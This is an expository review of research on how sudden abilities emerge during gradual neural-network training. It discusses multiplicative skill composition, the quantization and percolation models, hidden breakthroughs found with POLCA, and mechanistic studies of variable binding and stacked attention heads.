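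Two clusters of outcomes seem to support assembly, since a mechanism that varied only in strength might produce a spread of intermediate scores. The grammar experiment fits that reading best, because its runs end up following different rules. In the other tasks, the clusters could instead come from a mechanism that grows quickly. If it takes a twentieth of the training run to grow from negligible to full strength, and starts at a different time in every run, few runs will be halfway through that growth when training stops. Zhao and colleagues trained their addition models until they stopped improving on the practised lengths, so lack of time is a less likely explanation there, but it remains possible because performance on longer numbers could still have been changing.

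## Mathematical accounts of how gradual learning produces a sudden ability

Two families of mathematical models are meant to reconcile sudden abilities with smooth training. In one, an ability needs several component skills at once. These skills improve gradually, but accuracy on the combined task stays near zero until all of them are fairly good, and then it jumps. In the other, a network learns a great many skills abruptly but at different times, so the overall loss falls smoothly.

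### An ability as the product of its parts

Suppose that solving a word problem takes three skills: reading the question, choosing the right operation and calculating. If mistakes in the three are independent, the chance of a correct answer is the product of the three success rates. In this made-up training run, each skill improves steadily:

| Checkpoint | Reading | Choosing | Calculating | Average | Product |
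|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.81 |

The average climbs at a nearly constant rate, but the product stays close to zero for two checkpoints and then rises sharply, because the benefit of improving one skill depends on how good the others are. At the first checkpoint, raising the success rate for calculating by 0.1 adds 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.006 to the chance of a correct answer. At the last checkpoint, the same improvement adds 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.1 ≈ 0.09, or 15 times as much. Schaeffer and colleagues' exact-match example uses the same arithmetic, with successive tokens in place of skills.

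*Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) studied this effect in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Each image in the data showed one object, and three binary digits specified its shape (circle or triangle), size (large or small) and colour (red or blue). The 5,000 training images covered only four of the eight combinations: large red circles, large red triangles, small red circles and large blue circles. Three of the missing combinations differ from the nearest training combination in one property, and the fourth, the small blue triangle, differs in two.

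In every epoch, or pass through the training data, the researchers generated 50 images and used three simple classifiers to estimate the probabilities that each image had the requested shape, size and colour. They scored the model by multiplying the three probabilities, so random guessing would give 0.5³, or 0.125. The model drew rough shapes and sizes by the 4th epoch, but its objects stayed mostly red until about the 10th. Around the 20th epoch, it began to produce blue objects in combinations one property away from those in the training data. The small blue triangle appeared suddenly around the 40th. An additive score, which gives credit for each property separately, made progress towards that triangle look smooth.

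Whether the ability looks sudden therefore depends on the metric, as Schaeffer and colleagues argued for language models. Okawa and colleagues consider the additive score the misleading one. Under that score, a model does get substantial credit for producing a red triangle when the prompt specifies a blue triangle.

Their separate curves for the three properties complicate this explanation. The model was good at shape and size early, but colour held it back until late in training. When two factors are close to 1, the product is nearly equal to the third, so much of the final jump must have come from colour itself. The product explains why two good skills were not enough, but not why colour improved when it did, though blue was the rarer colour in the training data.

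Okawa and colleagues also give a simple formula for the time that a combination takes. If a network has a probability p of learning each of n skills at any step, learns them independently and never forgets them, the probability that it has all of them after t steps is

P = (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n.

With p = 0.05, this probability passes one half after 14 steps for a single skill, 31 for three skills, 53 for ten and 97 for a hundred. The time grows only logarithmically with the number of skills, so a network that has learned the basic skills would soon be able to combine them in very many ways.

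The skills in a real network may not be separable in this way. In another experiment, the only small objects in the training data were blue triangles. When the prompt specified a small circle, the model drew a small triangle, apparently because it had learned the size and the shape as one thing. Fine-tuning on large blue triangles did not correct the error, and fine-tuning on small circles made the model forget combinations it had learned.

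The order of learning held only partly for photographs of faces that varied in gender, smile and hair colour, because one new combination appeared before the model had mastered the training combinations. Okawa and colleagues present their results as hypotheses about larger models, and none of the experiments involved language.

### When combining the parts takes learning of its own

If the product fully explains the sudden ability, the network needs no new mechanism when the ability appears. In the word-problem example, all three skills already work some of the time at the second checkpoint, and afterwards they only become more reliable, so the change is a strengthening of several existing mechanisms.

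Multiplying the success rates of the separate skills predicts success on the whole task only if the network can already pass the result of one step to the next. If it still has to learn to do this, the ability's onset involves new connections between existing components, and tests of the separate skills would not reveal them.

Researchers could look for a missing connection by comparing accuracy on the whole task with accuracy on its parts. At the fourth checkpoint, multiplying the three success rates gives an expected accuracy of 0.48 if errors are independent. Even if the errors overlapped as little as possible, accuracy would be at least 0.85 + 0.80 + 0.70 − 2 = 0.35. An observed accuracy of 0.05 would therefore mean that something besides the separate skills was missing. The comparison is only valid if each skill works as well inside the word problem as it does alone.

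Fully trained language models do seem to have trouble combining skills. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, tested open models on linguistic and logical tasks that combine simpler ones. Adding examples of the simple tasks to the prompt could worsen performance on the combined task, because the models struggled to recognise which skills to use and combine them. They struggled even when the examples spelled out the intermediate steps. The experiments tested skills that models picked up from the prompt, so they do not show whether the ability to combine skills appears suddenly in training.

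### From falling loss to combinations of skills

Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, derive competence on combinations of skills from the fall in pretraining loss, without any assumptions about what happens inside the network. They start from a scaling law that researchers fitted to DeepMind's Chinchilla models, in which a model with N parameters and D training tokens has the loss

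L = 1.61 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28.

No model can remove the constant 1.61, because people could continue most texts in several ways. The other two terms are the excess loss, which includes errors from misunderstanding the text. Increasing both N and D tenfold roughly halves the excess loss, even though the total loss may hardly change.

In the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence," readers know that "they" refers to the councilmen. If a model gives each group a probability of one half, its loss on a question about the pronoun is log 2, and all of that is excess loss. Arora and Goyal assume that suitable multiple-choice questions can test the understanding of any piece of text, and that the average loss on these questions closely tracks the excess loss.

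They also assume that understanding each piece of text requires k skills, drawn at random from a very large set. They define a model's competence on a skill as the share of pieces requiring that skill for which the model answers the questions correctly.

If the average loss per piece is δ, then at most a share θ = 2δ of the pieces can have a loss of 1/2 or more, which Arora and Goyal count as a mistake. In principle, those mistakes could all fall on the same few skills. But because every piece mixes skills at random, there is a limit to how many skills can have far more than their share of mistakes. At least a share 1 − α of the skills have mistakes in at most a share βθ of their pieces, provided that

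H(θ) < kθ · D(βα‖α).

Here H(θ) = −θ log θ − (1−θ) log(1−θ), and D(x‖α) = x log(x/α) + (1−x) log((1−x)/(1−α)). The left side reflects the number of ways to choose which pieces contain mistakes, and the right side reflects how unlikely random links are to concentrate the mistakes that heavily. For example, with eight skills per piece, lowering θ from 10 to 5 per cent reduces the guaranteed maximum error rate on four fifths of the skills from about 31 to about 17 per cent.

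The argument extends to combinations of skills if the pieces of text are joined in pairs. A joined piece contains a mistake if either half does, so the share with mistakes at most doubles. Each joined piece uses 2k random skills, which can be treated as k random pairs. If scaling has halved the loss, the share of joined pieces with mistakes is again at most θ, and the original calculation applies to pairs of skills instead of single skills. A tenfold increase in scale therefore gives pairs the guarantee that single skills had before, and another tenfold increase does the same for groups of four.

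After a thousandfold increase, the guarantee covers groups of eight skills. With 10,000 skills, there are about 10³² such groups, far more than the 10¹³ tokens of training text in Arora and Goyal's example. The model must therefore be competent on many combinations it never saw.

This result depends on counting one mistake on a piece of text against every skill the text requires, even if only one of them failed. Arora and Goyal adopt this rule so that they don't have to define what it means to combine skills. But it also means that the model gets credit for a single skill only when it has used that skill successfully alongside k − 1 others. The theorem limits how mistakes can be distributed over combinations of skills, and it would hold whether the network combined them through a new mechanism or an old one.

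The theory also does not predict a sharp onset. Arora and Goyal prefer the term "slow emergence" because most tasks improve gradually with scale. Their guarantee begins only when θ falls below 1, which they compare to the first improvement on a task once the loss passes a threshold, but competence could start rising before then. The links in their graph join skills to texts and do not change during training, unlike in percolation, where a large cluster forms suddenly as links accumulate.

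### Many sudden skills under a smooth average

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose that a network acquires each skill suddenly, because it learns in indivisible units, or quanta, that it either has or lacks. A quantum might be a fact, an algorithm or some other basic skill. In their model, networks learn the most useful quanta first, and the frequencies with which quanta are useful follow a power law.

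In the simplest version, each token depends on one quantum, and the k-th most common quantum is relevant to a share

p_k = k^−(α+1)/ζ(α+1)

of tokens, where α is positive and the constant ζ(α+1) makes the shares add up to 1. Learning a quantum lowers the average loss on its tokens from b to a. A network that has learned the first n quanta then has the loss

L_n = a(p₁ + … + p_n) + b(p_{n+1} + p_{n+2} + …)
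= a + (b − a)(p_{n+1} + p_{n+2} + …)
≈ a + [(b − a)/(α·ζ(α+1))] · n^−α.

The last step replaces the sum over the remaining quanta with an integral of k^−(α+1) from n to infinity, which is n^−α/α. The result is a smooth power law, even though the model learns each quantum in one jump. The jumps become too small to see because the n-th quantum removes only about α/n of the loss that can still be removed. With α = 0.4, the tenth quantum removes about 4 per cent and the thousandth about 0.04 per cent.

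This also gives the familiar scaling laws. If every quantum uses the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N, and the removable loss falls as N^−α. If a network needs a fixed number of examples to learn a quantum, n grows with the amount of data D as D^(1/(α+1)), and the loss falls as D^(−α/(α+1)).

Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on 500 parity tasks. One part of the input selected the task, and the answer was the parity of three bits, specific to that task, among the other 100. Task frequencies followed a power law with α = 0.4. In small networks with a single hidden layer, the loss on each task stayed flat and then dropped, at a different time for each task, while the average loss across tasks fell smoothly. Networks with more neurons or more training data learned more of the tasks, roughly from most to least frequent.

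The sudden drops in loss seem to support assembly, as does the definition of a quantum as an indivisible module. But Barak's example also uses parity, and there the relevant weights grow gradually before the loss drops.

The evidence from language models is weaker. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia models of several sizes on about 10 million individual tokens. On some tokens the loss dropped at one particular size, but on most it dropped at several. They suggest that each of these latter tokens depends on several quanta, and call them polygenic, by analogy with traits that depend on many genes. But skills that improve gradually would produce similar curves. Michaud and colleagues say discreteness is probably their riskiest assumption, and acknowledge that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation. With one run per size, even the sharp drops could be noise.

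They also tried to find quanta by grouping 10,000 tokens according to which weights affected the loss on each token and in which direction. One group consisted of tokens that continued a sequence of numbers. Group size fell with rank as a power law with an exponent of about −1.24, compared with the −1.08 expected from the loss curve. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is consistent with the theory but also with quite different exponents.

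### Skills that compete or build on each other

The quantization model treats skills as independent, so how soon a network learns one should depend only on its frequency. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on two unrelated parity tasks, one ten times as frequent as the other. The rarer task took only about twice as long to learn, rather than the roughly ten times expected if the skills were independent. The network began to improve rapidly on it just after it had finished learning the common one.

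They attribute this to competition. Some optimisers limit how far each weight can move in one step, so the task with the largest gradient largely determines the direction. In their simplified model, u_i is the part of skill i that the network has yet to learn, and it shrinks at the rate

du_i/dt = −η · p_i·u_i / (Σ_j p_j·u_j + N₀),

where p_i is the frequency of the task, η sets the overall speed and N₀ represents wasted movement. Suppose that two tasks have frequencies of 0.95 and 0.05, and that N₀ is negligible. At first the rare skill gets 5 per cent of the available learning. Once the common skill is complete, it gets nearly all of it and improves about 20 times as fast. The onset of an ability can therefore have a cause outside its own mechanism, and the fact that one skill follows another does not show that it builds on it.

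Some skills build on others. In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) propose that a network next learns the skill with the highest ratio of demand to conditional complexity. Demand is the share of examples that require the skill, and conditional complexity is how hard the skill is to learn given those the network already has. In a run with 64 unrelated parity tasks, the network generally learned the more frequent ones first, and the fall in the average loss was 22.6 times as broad as the fall in the loss on the median task.

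They then made the answer to each task depend on two parities, one specific to that task and one shared with other tasks. The answer was 0 if both parities were 1, and 1 otherwise. A network that has learned only the specific parity can predict the answer with certainty when that parity is 0, but can do no better than chance when it is 1, so its average uncertainty is half a bit. The loss on one of the tasks fell to this level and paused there, then dropped again when the network learned the shared parity. Because learning the specific parity alone reduces the loss, the curve falls in two steps instead of one late drop.

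Whether a network learns the parts first depends on the data. When combined tasks were 1.1 times as frequent as their components, the network learned the components first. When they were five times as frequent, it learned most of the combined tasks first, apparently by a direct route that did not reuse the components. The same ability could therefore come from connecting parts the network had already learned or from a separate mechanism. Minniti and colleagues point out that a sudden improvement on a task cannot show whether the network acquired one reusable computation or several partial ones.

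### Looking for sudden changes under a smooth loss curve

If most tokens depend on several skills, sudden changes could be hidden even in the loss on a single token. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, developed a method called POLCA (Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation) to separate them. It divides the change in loss between two checkpoints among different directions in the space of the model's weights. For an example x and a direction b, the main term is

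(b · ∇L(x; θ_t)) × (b · (θ_{t+1} − θ_t)),

where θ_t stands for the weights at checkpoint t. The first factor is the slope of the loss on x along b, and the second is how far the weights moved along b. POLCA adds a small correction for curvature. The researchers chose directions in which the loss curved most sharply at various checkpoints, then grouped tokens whose loss along a given direction fell in a similar way over time.

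They first tested POLCA on a transformer with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. When they grouped tokens by their ordinary loss curves, the groups largely matched the positions of the digits in the answer. No group captured carrying, since even the best had a carry in only 51.4 per cent of its tokens. With POLCA, the best group reached 97.3 per cent. They also counted groups with a hidden breakthrough, meaning that the group's sharpest improvement began after step 1,000, when the average loss had levelled off. These made up 35.5 per cent of groups with POLCA and 0 per cent with the ordinary loss.

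They then trained a 40-million-parameter transformer on English Wikipedia and examined 26 directions. In 22 of them, at least one group of tokens fitted a simple grammatical description. One group was mostly "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Several groups changed suddenly along one direction while the ordinary loss on the same tokens remained smooth.

The number of breakthroughs depends heavily on the choice of directions. With random directions, the best group for carrying still reached 90.2 per cent, but only 3.1 per cent of groups had a hidden breakthrough. Some dependence is expected, since a random direction mixes many changes. But a smooth curve can be split into sudden pieces in many ways, so a sudden change along one direction does not by itself show that the model formed a discrete mechanism. The carrying result is more convincing because the group corresponds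 to a known step in addition that the researchers had not built into the method.

POLCA also cannot distinguish assembly from strengthening, because it does not test the components behind a drop in loss. It needs frequent checkpoints and a lot of computation, and Kangaslahti and colleagues applied it only to these two small models.

### Whether composite tasks follow their components

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, looked for an order of learning in much larger models. They wrote 53 simple tasks, such as copying a string, translating a word or turning "run" into "running". They also wrote 38 composite tasks, most of which chain simple ones, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". They tested public checkpoints of Pythia, OLMo and two other models, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, and recorded when accuracy on each task first passed a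 fixed level.

The models learned the tasks in a similar order, with copying early and multi-step arithmetic late. When the researchers defined onset as reaching 80 per cent accuracy, the rank correlation between two models' orders ranged from 0.64 to 0.93 and averaged 0.81 over 45 pairs. The average fell to about 0.5 when they instead defined onset as reaching a fraction of each model's own best score. They suggest this is because a weak model can reach half of a very low maximum without being able to do the task.

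In 54 of 76 cases, the composite task passed the threshold no earlier than either of its components. In 19 cases it passed before one of them, and in 3 it passed before both. All 3 involved finding a first letter. The simple version of that task used whole phrases such as "the cat went up the tree", while the composite versions used single words, so the composite input may have been easier.

The usual order, with component tasks learned before the composite task, is what we would expect if composite accuracy were simply the product of the component accuracies. A model that chains the steps can answer "RUNNING" only if it both forms the "-ing" word and capitalises it, so it can hardly reach 80 per cent on the composite task before it can do each step reliably. But the order would be the same if the model also had to learn to connect the steps, so comparing composite accuracy with the product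 of the component accuracies at each checkpoint would be more informative. The checkpoints were also tens of billions of tokens apart, and tasks that passed the threshold at the same checkpoint counted as being in the predicted order.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether a model's internals are related to the timing. For each task they computed a function vector, an average of the model's internal activations just before it gives a correct answer. They then used the accuracy curves of other tasks to predict how accuracy on a composite task had changed during training, giving more weight to tasks whose vectors were similar to the composite task's. The predictions explained between 68 and 84 per cent of the variation in accuracy over time, depending on the model. For translating a French word into English capitals, the predicted curve for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model differed from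 the real one by less than 2 percentage points on average.

When the researchers based the predictions on simple tasks alone, the average error rose by 13.5 percentage points, from about 10 to 24. They call this a composition bottleneck, meaning that the curves of composite tasks share something that their components' curves lack. A learned ability to connect steps would fit this result, but so would simply multiplying the steps' success rates. Multiplication lowers the curves of all composite tasks, so predictions from simple tasks would tend to be too high. Consistent with this second explanation, the simple tasks still predicted the shape of the curves fairly well, explaining 69 per cent of the variation on average, compared with 75 per cent for all tasks.

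The function vectors in this form cannot be used to predict an ability before it appears. The researchers computed them only from prompts that the model answered correctly, so the model must already be able to do the task at least sometimes.

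## Transformers trained on formal languages

A formal language is a set of strings that follow exact rules. Researchers who write the rules themselves know every regularity in the training data and can count how often each one has appeared during training, which is hardly possible with natural text. They can then check whether an ability appears just when the model learns the regularity it depends on.

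### A language with a grammar and word classes

In *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on a language with two kinds of rules. A grammar fixes the order of the parts of speech, and type constraints determine which words may occur together. An English equivalent of these constraints might allow "tall man" but not "tall telephone", though the language's actual words are arbitrary labels such as "subj5".

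The language has 900 entities, which serve as subjects and objects, and 18,000 properties. Each of its ten classes has 90 entities and 1,800 properties, and any property of a class is valid for any entity in that class. During training, each entity occurs with only 15 per cent of its valid properties, or 270. The remaining valid pairs never appear in training, so they can be used to test whether a model has learned the classes or only memorised pairs.

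Descriptive constraints determine which descriptors, such as "tall", fit an entity, and relative constraints determine which subjects and objects fit a verb. The language has only 200 verbs, so the model has far fewer combinations to learn for relative constraints than for descriptive ones.

In 80 per cent of the training examples, the model writes any valid sentence (free generation). In another 10 per cent, it restores the order of a shuffled sentence (unscrambling). In the last 10 per cent, it writes a valid sentence containing given words, such as "man" and "walked" (conditional generation). The transformer has two layers with two attention heads each. Training ran for up to 100,000 steps, with 128 newly sampled sentences per step, so sentences almost never repeated.

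Lubana and colleagues call an ability emergent if performance on a task that requires it improves discontinuously, several tasks improve this way at the same time, and the improvement coincides with the model learning a regularity in the process that generated the data. This definition is stricter than that of Wei and colleagues.

*A Percolation Model of Emergence* changed the wording of its definition of emergence between versions. In the 2024 version, the improvement only had to be nonlinear, and the model had to acquire a "structure", such as a pair of attention heads that copy earlier text. The 2025 version refers to regularities in the data instead of structures, and its example is sensitivity to context instead of attention heads. The new wording suits the experiments better because they mostly measure what the model has learned about the data, not which components it uses.

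### Three phases of learning

The model learned the grammar first, and was producing grammatical sentences after about 100 steps. Around then, when it unscrambled sentences, the share of words it put in the right place began to rise, but it still did poorly at unscrambling whole sentences.

After about 1,000 steps, just as the model's grammar reached its best level, accuracy on relative constraints rose from almost zero to perfect. The loss on all three tasks dropped at the same point. Soon afterwards, performance on unscrambling and conditional generation jumped. In unscrambling, the gain came from sentences that require only grammar and relative constraints. Accuracy on descriptive constraints stayed slightly above the 10 per cent expected from choosing properties at random, since one class in ten is right.

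Thousands of steps later, descriptive accuracy rose from this plateau to 30 to 35 per cent, growing roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. Accuracy on the other two tasks began to rise shortly afterwards. The curve bends where the rise begins but does not jump, so the third phase fits the 2024 condition of nonlinear improvement better than the 2025 condition of discontinuous improvement.

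Lubana and colleagues interpret the third phase as a change from memorising pairs to generalising over classes. They estimate that a model that had only memorised pairs would reach about 15 per cent accuracy after 10,000 steps. Guessing would contribute 10 percentage points, and memorisation would add 5 because the model would have seen about a third of the training pairs often enough to remember them. If it had memorised every training pair, its estimated accuracy would be 25 per cent, still below the observed accuracy.

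This estimate assumes that the test draws on all valid pairs equally. In free generation, however, the model chooses the pairs, so a model that had memorised every training pair could reuse them and score 100 per cent. The probabilities that the model gave to ready-made sentences are better evidence of generalisation. Sentences with valid pairs, most of which never occurred in training, were almost as probable as sentences with training pairs, while sentences that broke the type constraints became much less probable. These measurements covered whole sentences, so they do not isolate the descriptive constraints.

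### When scattered pairs form one cluster

To explain the timing of the third phase, Lubana and colleagues treat each class as a graph with entities on one side and properties on the other. A link joins an entity to a property once the model has seen them together. If "man" has occurred with "walk" and "stoic", and "lawyer" has occurred only with "walk", a path leads from "lawyer" through "walk" and "man" to "stoic". The model could then infer that "stoic lawyer" is valid.

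The researchers express this with a matrix D, which has a row for each entity and a column for each property. In the simplest case, an entry is 1 if the pair has occurred and 0 if it has not. The entries of

T⁽ⁿ⁾ = (DDᵀ)ⁿD

count the routes of 2n + 1 links between an entity and a property. With the links above and one between "telephone" and "ring", the entry for "lawyer" and "stoic" is 0 in D but 1 in DDᵀD. The entry for "lawyer" and "ring" stays 0 for every n, because no path joins them.

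Percolation theory describes how such paths spread as links accumulate. Suppose there are |E| entities and |K| properties, and each possible link is present with probability p. An entity reached by one link has on average p(|K| − 1) further properties, and each of these leads on average to p(|E| − 1) further entities. One entity therefore leads to

R = p²(|E| − 1)(|K| − 1)

new ones. If R is below 1, the chains soon die out and the graph consists of many small clusters. If R is above 1, a chain can keep growing until it takes in a sizeable share of the graph. The threshold is at R = 1, which gives

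p_c = 1/√((|E| − 1)(|K| − 1)) ≈ 1/√(|E||K|).

There are |E||K| possible links, so the number present at the threshold is about p_c|E||K| ≈ √(|E||K|).

For one class with 90 entities and 1,800 properties, the number of links required is √162,000, or about 402 of the 162,000 entity-property pairs. Only 15 per cent of the pairs can occur in training, but this hardly changes the number required, because both the possible links and the paths between them become sparser.

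With 402 links, an entity has about 4.5 links on average and a property about 0.22, so most properties have none yet. The large cluster therefore starts small, and its size grows in proportion to p − p_c, so percolation theory predicts a bend in the curve, like the one in the third phase.

If the number of properties in the class quadruples to 7,200, the number of possible links also quadruples, to 648,000. The threshold only doubles, to √648,000 ≈ 805 links. If the model learns new links at a steady rate, it needs twice as many training steps to reach the threshold. In general, the onset should come after a number of steps proportional to |K|^0.5.

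### How well the theory predicts the timing

Lubana and colleagues tested this on languages with between 14,800 and 38,800 properties. They divided the number of training steps by |K|^a, where |K| is the number of properties, and looked for the exponent a that made the curves for different languages bend at the same point.

| Language | Exponent for descriptive constraints | Exponent for unscrambling accuracy |
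|---|---|---|
| 900 entities, 10 classes | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 1,800 entities, 10 classes | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 900 entities, 2 classes | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Descriptive constraints followed the prediction in all three settings. The timing of grammar and relative constraints did not depend on the number of properties, so a larger vocabulary did not slow all learning.

But the range of languages is narrow. The largest has 2.6 times as many properties as the smallest, so with an exponent of 0.5 the bend in its curve comes 1.6 times as late. On one measure, the average probability of a valid property, exponents between 0.5 and 1 matched the curves about equally well when the researchers also rescaled the curves' height. They chose 0.5 because it lined up the bends better without that rescaling.

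The theory also does not predict when the onset occurs. About a quarter of the sentences are descriptive, so each step supplies roughly 32 pairs, or about three per class. At that rate, a class would have 402 links after about 130 steps, when the model has barely learned the grammar. The onset came thousands of steps later.

If a pair must appear four times to count as a link, as Lubana and colleagues assumed when estimating memorisation, the threshold moves to roughly step 7,300, much closer to the observed onset. But the exponent would then be about 0.85, because repeated appearances of the same pair become rarer as the number of pairs grows. To get both the late onset and an exponent of 0.5, something else would have to slow the learning of every link by the same large factor.

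The percolation threshold does not explain unscrambling. With an exponent of 1.5, the onset comes 4.2 times as late in the largest language as in the smallest. A separate fit that located the bend in each curve directly gave an exponent of 1.4. In the 2024 version, Lubana and colleagues say they have no explanation, but suspect an interaction with other mechanisms because the exponent moved towards 2 when they doubled the number of entities. The main text of the 2025 version omits this result and suggests that unscrambling takes longer because the model also has to learn a circuit that uses the grammar and the type constraints.

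A measurement in the appendix supports this suggestion. During unscrambling, the rank the model gave to valid properties followed an exponent of about 0.5. The model seems to have learned which properties fit an entity when percolation predicts it would, but to have used this knowledge for unscrambling only later. If so, the onset of unscrambling depends on the model connecting information it already has to the task.

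*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, summarises the percolation account as the claim that a capability appears if and only if a graph of learned regularities percolates. The experiments do not support a claim this strong, because the threshold matches the timing of only one of the three phases, and the task that depends on that phase follows a different exponent.

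### How much of this is internal evidence

The links in the percolation model join words in the training data, not components of the network. The threshold therefore marks when the data contains enough information to infer a class, and either hypothesis could describe how the network responds. Under assembly, the network would form new connections that apply what it has learned about one entity to others in the class. Under strengthening, the vectors for entities of the same class might grow more alike from early in training, until their similarity affected the output. A probe for class membership, trained at checkpoints before the onset, could help distinguish the two hypotheses, but Lubana and colleagues relied mainly on outputs.

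Their internal evidence is the attention patterns they recorded every 1,000 steps. By step 1,000, attention had become concentrated on a few positions. In sentences with a verb and an object, the object's position attended strongly to the verb, and after about step 5,000 this pattern changed little except to become sharper. In descriptive sentences, the positions of the linking verb and the descriptor attended little to the subject until about step 30,000, and much more afterward.

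The late change in descriptive sentences is what one would expect if the model had started using the subject to choose a descriptor. But the recordings cannot show how the grammar developed, because the model was already producing grammatical sentences by step 100 and the first recording after the start of training is at step 1,000. The researchers also did not alter the attention patterns to test whether the output depended on them.

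Other work on synthetic tasks has measured internal changes more directly. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, in *The emergence of sparse attention*, found that the time small transformers take to start concentrating their attention also follows power laws in the structure of the task. Chaudhari, in *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, trained a small transformer to predict line breaks in fixed-width text. Its predictions became accurate at about the time character counts became arranged along a curve in its hidden states.

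Good outputs alone can be misleading about what procedure a model has learned. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) describes two-layer transformers that determined which nodes of a 20-node graph are connected. On new random graphs of the kind used in training, they got almost every graph entirely right. On graphs made of two separate chains or two fully connected groups, they got almost none right, and adding layers did not help. The models had learned shortcuts that work on typical random graphs rather than a general procedure for following links.

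### Variable binding in symbolic programs

In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) used patching to see when a general procedure replaces a shortcut. They trained a 12-layer transformer with 37.8 million parameters on short programs. Each program has 16 assignments, such as "b = 8", "q = b" and "z = q", followed by a query for the value of one variable. To find the value of z, the model has to trace it to q, then to b, then to 8. These chains have one to four steps, and each program also contains chains that are irrelevant to the query.

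Wu and colleagues divide the training into three phases:

| Training steps | Accuracy | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 800 | About 12% | Answers with a digit, but little better than chance |
| 1,200 to 14,000 | Rises quickly to 56% | Mostly answers with the digit on the first or second line |
| 34,000 to 105,400 | Over 99% | Follows chains of all four lengths |

The early-line shortcut works because the program generator tends to put the digit that ends a long chain near the top of the program. The change to the general procedure began around step 14,000.

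For each program, the researchers made a copy that differed only in the digit at the end of the queried chain. They then patched activations from the copy into the original run to see which ones made the model switch to the new digit.

In the final model, if the digit was on the first line, an early layer usually moved it straight to the last position of the program. Otherwise, heads in layers 6 and 7 moved it to the next assignment in the chain, heads in layers 7 to 9 carried it further along, and heads in layer 11 brought it to the last position. One head in layer 8 handled both the second and the third step, so the model does not have a separate set of heads for each step.

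Patching earlier checkpoints showed the second route developing over time. In one-step programs, a position in layer 6 began to influence the answer first, then a position in layer 10, and both strongly influenced it by training step 60,000. For longer chains, the corresponding positions began to matter later, and their influence remained weaker.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the general mechanism builds on the early shortcuts and does not replace them. The evidence for this is good for the first line, where patching the direct route changed the answer in more than 80 per cent of cases throughout the rest of training. For the second line, however, the direct route worked only early on, and the general mechanism later took over. The patching results show the general mechanism operating alongside the shortcut and overriding it where it would give the wrong digit. The conclusion therefore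 does not mean that the general mechanism is made from the shortcut's parts.

Assembly predicts a route that has no effect at first and a large effect later. But the researchers counted a patch as successful only if it made the new digit the model's top answer, so a weak early effect in the right direction would have counted as a failure. They also measured how much each patch raised the new digit's score, but only for the final model. Taking the same measurement at every checkpoint would show whether the route had no effect at first.

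The representations that the general mechanism uses may have been forming while the model still relied on the shortcut. The researchers found 10 directions in the hidden states that represent digits and 26 that represent variable names. Swapping only the parts of the hidden states along these directions changed the answer as intended in 92 per cent of cases for digits and 87 per cent for variable names. In plots from training steps 1,200, 17,600 and 105,400, the groups for different digits and names were further apart in each successive plot, although three snapshots are too few to establish when the representations formed.

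### A task that requires a minimum number of layers

Some models are too small to contain the mechanism for following a chain. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (Muşat, 2024) defines a retrieval task in which the input contains pairs of symbols, such as BC and AB, mixed with pairs from other chains. Given the query A, the model has to find B and then C. When the chain has only one step, this is the task that induction heads perform.

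Muşat proves that a transformer needs at least log₃(2D) layers to follow a chain of D steps. The proof assumes that a position can draw on another only if the two already share some information, such as the same symbol, and that it then receives everything stored at the other position, which is more than a real attention head could pass on.

The query and the answer are 2D links apart, because each step goes from a symbol to its other occurrence and from there to its partner. A position that has gathered information about one stretch of the chain can, in the next layer, add at most an equally long stretch on either side. The stretch therefore at most triples with each layer, so after t layers it covers no more than 3^t links. To reach the answer, the model needs 3^t ≥ 2D, or

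t ≥ log₃(2D).

Five steps require at least three layers, since log₃10 is about 2.1. The real minimum may be higher because the proof doesn't account for limits on the information an attention head can carry or the rule that a position can use information only from earlier positions.

Muşat trained 64 transformers with one to eight layers on chains of five steps and had them output every symbol along the chain. Models needed more layers to find the later symbols. In every run, the model learned to find the first symbol before the second, the second before the third, and so on.

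Another 64 transformers had to output only the last symbol, on easier chains of three steps, and none of them learned the task, even those with enough layers. Muşat's explanation is that the intermediate symbols act as an implicit curriculum, in which each symbol gives the model a slightly harder task that it can learn by adding to what it already does.

To see how the mechanism forms, Muşat followed a 24-layer transformer with one head per layer as it learned chains of four steps, saving a checkpoint every 80 training steps. The model improved slowly for the first 450 of 800 passes through the data. Then heads in layers 14 and 21 abruptly formed an induction mechanism that found the first symbol. Soon afterwards, a head in layer 22 began using their output to find the second. Heads in layers 23 and 24 later began finding the third and fourth.

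This is more direct evidence of assembly than the percolation study provides. Each late head adds a step to a mechanism that already works, so much of the machinery for a four-step chain exists before the model can complete one. An observer who knew the circuit could predict the ability before it appeared. The finding is limited, however, because Muşat dated a head's appearance by when its average attention to the relevant position passed 0.5, a threshold a head could approach gradually, and because the circuit was tested, by removing other parts of the model, only after training.

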